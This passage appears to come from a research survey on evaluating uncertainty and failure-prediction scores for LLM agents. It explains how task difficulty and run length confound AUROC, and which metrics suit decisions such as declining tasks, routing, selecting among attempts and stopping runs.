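Adjusting for length can also remove the information an evaluator is looking for. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one task, so difficulty is fixed. In 60 of them it makes no mistake, finishes in 15 steps and succeeds 54 times. In the other 40 it makes a mistake before step 10, takes extra steps trying to repair it, finishes at step 40 and succeeds 4 times. A detector that flags every mistake predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.89.

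An evaluator who compares only runs of the same realised length will get an AUROC of 0.50. Every 15-step run is free of mistakes and every 40-step run contains one, so the detector ties on every comparison. At step 10, however, all 100 attempts are still going, and the detector's AUROC is 0.89. Statisticians call this problem over-adjustment. The evaluator has controlled for run length, which is a consequence of the mistakes the score is meant to detect. This is a realistic worry for agents, since Lin and colleagues found that failing ALFWorld runs often used up their budget after an early error.

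Matching runs on realised length can reverse a signal when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps on an easy task when it makes a mistake, and half of those runs succeed. On a hard task, it takes 40 steps without a mistake, and 30% of those runs succeed. Among the 40-step runs, those with a mistake succeed more often, so an accurate mistake detector looks worse than chance at predicting failure.

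Regressing length out can also remove some of a score's ability to predict failure. The warning flag appears in 52% of the long runs and 28% of the short ones because more of the long runs fail. Fitting a line to all runs treats that difference as an effect of length and subtracts it, which lowers the flag's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.57. Janes and Pepe's method avoids this error by comparing each failure with successes of the same length, since the flag appears in 20% of successes at either length. Fitting the line only to successful runs also avoids the error. Neither method would fix the mistake detector in the example above, because the few successful 40-step runs contain mistakes too.

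Another option is to include the outcome in the regression. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared written reasoning in correct and incorrect answers this way:

$$\text{feature} = \beta \cdot \text{correct} + \text{log length} + \text{agent} + \text{item}$$

On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong answers contained about 0.44 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right answers of similar length (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69). On a second set of problems, Cortes, there was no detectable difference in hedging, but wrong answers repeated more of their own phrases. Neither feature worked reliably on both sets. The regression gives each agent and each item its own constant, but an agent may still find particular items unusually hard, so the regression does not hold difficulty completely fixed for each agent.

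*U-Space* (2026) warns that length-matched evaluation "remains observational" and uses an intervention instead. The researchers kept the question and answer fixed, lengthened the reasoning between them without adding information that should change the model's certainty, and measured how the uncertainty estimates changed. Some rose while others fell, which the study attributes to their aggregation rules. This kind of experiment can show whether length itself changes a score, but not whether the score predicts failure.

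| Control | Question it answers | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Same step index | Which of the runs still going at this step will fail? | Task difficulty |
| Same task | Which attempts at this task fail? | Length, since failed attempts often last longer |
| Same task and step index | Which of this task's attempts still going at this step will fail? | Other differences between the attempts, such as tokens used |
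| Same realised length | Which of the finished runs that took equally long failed? | Task difficulty; it also hides errors that lengthened the run |
| Length regressed out | Does the score vary with the outcome beyond its average trend with length? | Task difficulty; the result depends on the fitted line |

The third row applies to a live monitor. An evaluator who wants to know what a score predicts beyond a finished run's length can use the fourth row, but a low result there does not prove that the score misses mistakes.

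### Agreement between repeated runs

Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions and counted the distinct action sequences each model produced per question. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they produced at most two distinct sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they produced four or more. Mehta says this gap remains after controlling for task difficulty.

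The main control sorts questions into easy (at least 80%), medium (40–79%) and hard (below 40%) groups by mean correctness over all four models. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points. The last column weights the three groups by their number of questions.

| Model | All questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 | 15.6 |
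| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 | 7.5 |

The gap shrinks by more than half for every model and disappears for Claude. Some groups are tiny, such as the eight easy questions on which GPT-5 took four or more paths. Mehta attributes the negative gaps on hard questions to strict scoring, which marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". Under a looser word-overlap score, the gaps on hard questions range from 9 to 16 points in the expected direction. In a second control that treats difficulty as a continuous variable, the correlation between the number of paths and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

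Mehta's control measures difficulty as mean correctness over four models, which can differ from difficulty for any one of them. If three models always solve a question and Gemini solves it 20% of the time, the average is 80% and the question counts as easy. Gemini's gap among easy questions may therefore still reflect how likely Gemini is to fail. If Gemini's own success probability on a question were held fixed, no property of the question, including the number of paths, could improve a forecast of Gemini's next attempt. The results that remain after Mehta's control are evidence that path counts detect which questions are hard for a particular model.

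The study does not control for length, which affects the number of distinct paths. If two runs choose the same action 90% of the time at each step, their paths are identical 73% of the time over 3 steps and 43% of the time over 8 steps. Mehta found correlations of 0.50 to 0.74 between a question's mean number of steps and its number of distinct paths.

Path count gives every attempt at a question the same score, and so does answer entropy, which measures how widely the question's ten answers are spread. Neither can be used to rank attempts at the same question. The best such measure for each model (path count for Gemini, answer entropy for the other three) predicted a wrong majority answer with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, entirely from differences between questions. Agreement can distinguish attempts if each one is scored by the share of the others that reached the same answer. When seven of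 ten attempts agree and the other three give three different answers, the seven score 6/9 and the three score 0. This ranks correct attempts first if the majority is right and last if it is wrong.

Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points over a single run, and the models took a consistent path to a wrong answer on 5.5–10% of questions. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models then answered only 54–62% of questions. In this data, agreement is therefore mostly useful for choosing which questions to answer.

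### Length as the score

Some researchers use the length of the working that a reasoning model writes out before answering as its uncertainty score. Length then can't be held fixed, so difficulty is the only sensible control. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten data sets. Averaged over data sets and prompts, length came within two or three AUROC points (out of 100) of the models' stated confidence. Putting the two scores on a common scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons on the larger models.

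Devic and colleagues considered whether length is a useful signal only because hard problems need more working, and report that it remains a strong signal after they control for difficulty. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes this as a finding about subsets of problems, with a weaker signal on the harder ones. Comparing answers within subsets has the same limits as Mehta's easy, medium and hard groups, because difficulty still varies inside each subset. A high AUROC could therefore come from ranking problems as well as from ranking answers to one problem.

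The two studies disagree about where the signal comes from. Devic and colleagues found it only after training for reasoning, and link it to "forking" tokens such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next word is especially uncertain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested eight models on 500 mathematics problems, and length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for every model. The average was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, scored highest. The researchers had predicted the opposite. When they applied the length signal fitted on one benchmark to another, its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, more than for any other signal they measured.

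Comparing repeated answers to the same problem gives more direct evidence because it holds difficulty fixed. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 150 mathematics and science problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem, by 5,541 tokens on average for the 1.5B model and 5,910 for the 7B model. But these averages can hide problems where the pattern reverses. Bulut found the reverse on two problems with another sample from the same 7B model family, where wrong answers were a quarter to a sixth as long as right ones. Length therefore does contain information about the attempt, but treating longer attempts as riskier will sometimes rank them backwards.

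### The shape of a run

A more elaborate score uses changes in how abstract the agent's reasoning is. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, split a run's reasoning into chunks and asked a language model which of two chunks was more abstract. From many such comparisons they estimated a level $s_i$ for each chunk, using a ranking model that for pairs takes the form

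$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

A trained classifier predicts failure from the shape of the curve that the levels form over the run. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 on SWE-agent runs. In the SWE-agent collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached 0.945. An AUROC of 0.89 alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the classifier is a good monitor or just a good measure of task difficulty.

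Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin compared their score with length on a set of science-olympiad problems. They discarded the attempts their classifier rated poorly and plotted accuracy against the share of attempts kept. Their curve was above that of a length-only baseline at every point, so the score contains information that length does not. That information could be task difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks equally often, solving one nine times in ten and the other once in ten. Keeping only attempts at the easy task raises accuracy from 50% to 90% without assessing any individual attempt.

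Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's other result is better evidence about whether the score can distinguish between attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each problem, and using the classifier raised the success rate from 58.2% to 68.0%. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have raised it to about 83%. If the classifier chose one attempt for every problem, difficulty can't explain the gain, because a score that tracked only difficulty would be the same for all five attempts. Choosing by that score would be random and leave the success rate at 58.2%. If the classifier could skip whole problems, however, the gain could have come from skipping the hard ones. They also report negative results on the hardest GPQA questions and on reasoning from Qwen3-30B, so the signal does not carry over to every model and task.

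### Confidence at the last step

Li and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.85 for last-step confidence across five models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam. Individual combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 0.744 to 0.921. They ran each task eight times but pooled the runs. They did not compare confidence with run length or between attempts at the same task, though their data would allow both tests.

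Their agreement scores give some idea of what task-level information can achieve. They computed ten such scores from the eight answers to each task, for two of the models. On the two browsing benchmarks, the best agreement score was 0.015 to 0.071 below last-step confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best was 0.020 above it for one model and 0.078 above it for the other. Picking the best of ten slightly inflates the agreement results. Even so, much of the 0.85 may come from recognising hard questions.

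Li and colleagues controlled for difficulty in a separate analysis of path switching, which is their explanation for why early confidence is uninformative. They sorted GLM-4.7's BrowseComp tasks by how many of the eight runs succeeded, then measured the AUROC of confidence just before the agent's last change of search direction and five steps after it.

| Successes in eight runs | AUROC before last switch | AUROC five steps after |
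|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3–5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6–8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

The rise appears in all three groups, so differences in difficulty between the groups do not explain it. But tasks within a group still differ in difficulty. For example, a task with no successes in eight runs is grouped with one that has two. The analysis also depends on knowing which switch was the last, which nobody knows during a run. The analysis supports path switching as an explanation but does not test whether the 0.85 would hold within tasks.

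The early results are weak partly because the researchers' main prompt asked for confidence that the current search would find useful information, not that the run would succeed. But when they also asked one model about eventual success, in two different ways, they found the same pattern of weak early prediction and a sharp rise at the end.

Their most promising early signal came from a second model, GLM-5.1, which looked for warning signs such as repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. Halfway through a run, this monitor's AUROC was 0.680, against 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. But the halfway point depends on the run's final length, so longer runs have had more time to accumulate failed searches by then. Part of the monitor's lead may therefore come from length, and another part from difficulty.

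### Attempts at the same task, compared at the same turn

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues come closest to holding both factors fixed, by comparing a model's attempts at the same task after the same number of turns. In the SWE-agent runs, within-task AUROC rose with more turns, but the later figures covered fewer runs. To keep the sample constant, they followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, and it still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The agent's behaviour therefore provides some information about the attempt as it goes on.

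Training a predictor directly on pairs of attempts at the same task did not recover much more within-task signal. Its within-task AUROC was 0.526, 0.535 and 0.547 after one, three and five turns. The researchers also tested EarlyEval, a published tool for predicting agent failure early, on coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when within-task AUROC cannot exceed 0.50. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end of the run, while the pooled figure reached 0.77. Hathidara's live training in ALFWorld also brought no detectable gain when the comparison held both task and step fixed.

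Uncertainty scores seem to predict less for stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual figures are noisy. If the 500 mixed combinations of model and task were spread evenly, each model would have about 29, and the AUROC of a random score would vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.075. The AUROCs for the two strongest models are therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the weakest model's is well above it. In the SWE-agent runs, AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8B Llama model and 0.569 for the 405B one. The models differ in more than capability, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do not claim that capability causes the decline. But a within-task result from a small model may overstate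 how well the same score would work on a stronger agent.

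## Which decisions need more than a measure of difficulty

A score that only recognises hard tasks is still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, send to a stronger model or pass to a person. Pooled AUROC roughly measures how well a score supports these decisions, because nearly all of its pairs compare runs on different tasks. A difficulty score can't help pick the best of several attempts at one task, or judge whether the current run has gone wrong, because it gives every attempt at a task the same number.

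### Declining hard tasks

Suppose an agent receives 500 easy tasks, which it solves 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. If it attempts them all, it solves 500, or 50%. If the operator declines the hard tasks, the agent solves 450 of the remaining 500. The success rate rises to 90%, and coverage, the share of tasks attempted, falls to 50%. The operator gives up 50 successes to avoid 450 failures, which is worthwhile if the harm from a failure is more than a ninth of the benefit from a success.

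A score that identifies the task has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 here. AUROC is only a rough guide to the score's value because it averages over all thresholds, ignores the resources needed to attempt each task, and can be high for a score that is available only after the run ends. A risk–coverage curve is a more direct guide because it plots the failure rate among accepted tasks against the share of tasks accepted.

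Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the value of knowing task difficulty by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget, using ten attempts by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. With 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53.0 on average. Ranking them by another model's success rate divided by the task's average token use solved 166.6, close to the 172.9 solved by a policy given the true success rates. Some of the gain comes from choosing tasks that use few tokens, and an operator could not copy the policy exactly because the token averages came from the recorded runs. Success rates from another model can also mislead, as on SWE-rebench, where a policy that started from them solved 46.1 tasks, against 52.5 for one that started with no information.

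Hathidara measured a similar use of stated confidence in live ALFWorld runs. Among the first three steps of each attempt, 49% of the 10% with the highest confidence came from successful attempts before training and 56–66% after it, against a base rate of 20%. The intervals are wide (32% to 68% for the untrained agent), but those for three of the four paired gains excluded zero. The control trained only on formatting did not improve. The gain seems to come from recognising tasks, which is enough for an operator deciding where the agent may proceed unsupervised.

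Training did not help when the operator chose whole tasks. On the half of tasks with the highest average early confidence, the untrained agent succeeded 36.2% of the time and the trained ones 34.9–36.2%. The base rate was 20.1%, so even a perfect choice of half the tasks could not exceed 40.2%, which left little room for improvement.

### Routing to a stronger model or a person

Routing decisions depend on how much better the stronger model would do, not just on how hard the task is for the cheaper one. Suppose the cheap model solves one kind of task 20% of the time and the strong model 80%, while on another kind the rates are 2% and 5%. A router that uses a score predicting the cheap model's failures would escalate the second kind first, even though this raises the success rate by only 3 percentage points, compared with 60 for the first kind.

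*Scrouting* (2026) replayed several learned routers on published results from three coding benchmarks. None solved more tasks than the strongest model did alone, because that model also solved most of the tasks the weaker ones solved. Routing can still save money on these benchmarks, and to do so the router only has to predict when the cheaper model will be enough, which a measure of difficulty for that model does.

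A router that aims to save money should beat a random split of tasks between models. If a cheap model solves 50% of tasks at $1 each and a strong one solves 70% at $5, sending a random half to each solves 60% at an average of $3. This baseline can be hard to beat. In a pilot on 44 coding tasks in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the model Kimi K3 chose its own reasoning effort for each task. It matched the 79.5% success rate of a random allocation and cost 3.1% less.

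A task description may not contain enough information to choose the right model. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that of two similar bug reports, one may need only a typo fixed and the other a rewrite of several modules. Its router lets the cheap model work for a few turns, then reads the partial run and decides whether to escalate to a stronger model. The paper proves that an ideal router never does worse with this extra information, but a router trained on limited data could. The exploratory turns also use tokens. The partial run is useful even if it shows only how hard the task is.

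When an agent defers to a person, the result also depends on what that person does. If people solve 80% of the 500 hard tasks in the example above, they and the agent together solve 850 of 1,000. If nobody attempts those tasks, the total is 450. The deferral rate is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, raises the same objection to judging a system by its deferral rate, and instead weighs reliability, human oversight and cost together. It also distinguishes passing a result to a reviewer from cases where "indeterminate" is the correct answer.

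### Who bears the cost of a rejected category

A threshold on a difficulty score can exclude whole categories of task. On LiveClawBench, agents failed 71% of runs in the middle difficulty tier. An operator who accepts only tasks with at least an even chance of success would decline most of that tier, including many tasks the agent would have solved. The people who bring those tasks would have to wait for a person or go without help, while the operator's reported success rate would go up. Operators should therefore report success as a share of all requests as well as of accepted ones.

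Declining a category of tasks also stops the operator from collecting evidence about it, so the operator would not find out if a new model could solve those tasks. Attempting a small random sample of the declined tasks keeps the estimate current and measures how many successes the rule gives up.

Operators can often make the same split using the category label instead. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that on LiveClawBench, difficulty tier and domain ranked runs better than predictors based on the run itself. The labels are available before the run starts and use no compute, and if an operator declines a task, the person who submitted it can see the reason and dispute it.

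An uncertainty score is worth computing if it can separate easier from harder tasks within a category. Suppose a category has 100 tasks, of which the agent solves 40 with probability 0.65 and 60 with probability 0.05. The average success rate is 29%, so a rule based on the category label would decline all of them. A rule based on a score that separates out the 40 easier tasks would accept those and keep 26 of the 29 expected successes, along with 14 expected failures. An evaluation should therefore check whether the score ranks tasks within each category, which a pooled AUROC over all categories can hide.

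### Picking the best of several attempts

Now suppose the agent makes two independent attempts at one task, each with success probability $p$, and the operator keeps the one with the higher confidence. Both succeed with probability $p^2$. Exactly one succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the score then picks it with probability $a$, the within-task AUROC. The chance that the chosen attempt is a success is

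$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a.$$

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$, makes two independent attempts and keeps the one with the better score. Its success rate is then $p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$, where $a$ is the probability that the score ranks a successful attempt above a failed one on the same task. At $p = 0.5$, the success rate is 0.50 for $a = 0.5$, 0.60 for $a = 0.7$ and 0.75 for a perfect score. A score that only measures difficulty has $a = 0.5$, so the second attempt doesn't raise the success rate on any task, however high the score's pooled AUROC. The improvement over a single attempt is $2p(1-p)(a - 0.5)$. At $a = 0.7$, that is 0.10 for a task the agent solves half the time but only 0.036 for one it solves 90% or 10% of the time. A difficulty score can therefore help decide which tasks to attempt twice, but not which attempt to keep.

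AUROC does not determine how well a score selects among more than two attempts, because only the top-ranked attempt matters. For example, two successes and two failures could be ranked success, failure, failure, success or failure, success, success, failure. Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.5, but only the first puts a success on top. *SWE-RM* (2025) compared two verifiers, models that judge whether an attempt is correct. They did about equally well at picking the best attempt, but only one reliably separated solved from unsolved runs. An evaluator should therefore measure selection directly.

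*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier that chooses among five recorded attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, so the choice mattered on only 36. The verifier works out what the task requires, then runs checks on the files and programs each attempt left behind. It received credit on 30 of the 36 tasks, against 24 for a method that used the same model to score the written record of the run. The totals over all 89 tasks, 80 and 74, make the difference look smaller because they include the 53 tasks where the choice couldn't matter.

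The scoring rule may make the new verifier look better than it is. Sun and colleagues gave credit whenever a passing attempt was ranked top or tied for top, so a verifier that tied all five attempts would get credit on all 36 tasks. They ranked attempts by five possible verdicts and then by the number of minor violations, so ties are likely. Someone who has to deliver one attempt would sometimes choose a failing one from a tie.

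A verifier that can partly tell right answers from wrong ones can still do worse than a simple vote. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested selection on questions about videos. One weak verifier answered 32.5% of the questions correctly alone and reached 51.8% by choosing among another model's answers. Taking the other model's most common answer to each question would have scored 7.1 points higher. Voting requires checking which answers match, so it suits short answers better than code changes.

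*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) found that extra runs helped only if the verifier could tell successes from plausible failures. Its verifiers chose from up to ten runs on 14 tasks, where a single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. A small model can be a good verifier. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the small verifier reached 78.0% and Gemini 75.8%.

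### Judging a run in progress

Restarting a run replaces its chance of success with that of a fresh attempt. If the score reflects only difficulty, the two chances are equal and the restart wastes the tokens already used. Stopping without a restart can save tokens on a hard task, but the operator could have saved more by declining the task at the start.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor for coding agents, partly on pairs of a successful and a failed run at the same task, matched for progress. With an alarm set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 14.6–20.4% of tokens across four agent models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on step count saved 11.4%. The monitor therefore did better than step count alone, but its token savings cannot show whether it distinguishes successful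 from failed attempts at the same task, since stopping runs on hard tasks also saves tokens.

With the alarm set to stop a quarter of would-be successes, restarting from scratch raised the share of problems solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%. If the alarm hit that target, the stopped runs would have solved about 16.7% of all problems, and the fresh attempts solved about 16.9%. One would expect such similar results from an alarm that detected only difficulty. When the new attempt could also use the code edits from the stopped run, the share rose to 71.8%, so most of the gain came from reusing those edits.

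Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared using a monitor to stop runs with choosing which tasks to attempt, on 250 held-out SWE-bench tasks using Laguna-XS.2. Stopping runs alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, than choosing tasks by difficulty and token use. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy did not help. In tests with simulated monitors, stopping runs after five turns became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. Real early monitors reached 0.50–0.55. The 0.84 and 0.93 thresholds depend on the budget and benchmark, and they are less relevant to a deployment that must attempt every request, because they were calculated for an operator who may skip tasks.

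An agent's stated confidence is a better signal of failure at the end of a run than partway through. Li and colleagues flagged web-research runs whose stated confidence was below 80%. Of the runs flagged halfway through, 68% went on to fail, barely above the overall failure rate of 62%. Of the runs flagged at the end, 95% had failed, although the flag caught only 46% of all failures. Restarting a finished run when its final confidence was low also gave higher accuracy than making the agent reflect mid-run, for a similar number of steps.

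That comparison does not prove that final confidence distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same task. The restarted agent was told that its previous answer was probably wrong, and that message could help on any task the agent usually fails, even if difficulty alone triggered the restart. Restarting the same number of runs with the same message, but choosing them by task difficulty, would show whether final confidence adds anything beyond difficulty.

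### Metrics and baselines for each decision

| Decision | Metric | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a task | Risk–coverage curve, with pooled AUROC as a rough summary | Success rate of the task's category |
| Route to a stronger model | Success rate at equal cost | Random split between the models; always using the strongest |
| Pass to a person | Joint success of agent and person, with the person's workload | Deferral by category label |
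| Pick one of several attempts | Success of the chosen attempt on tasks with mixed outcomes | Random choice; majority vote where answers are comparable |
| Stop or restart a run | Within-task AUROC at a fixed step; tasks solved per token budget | Step count; choosing tasks by difficulty and cost |
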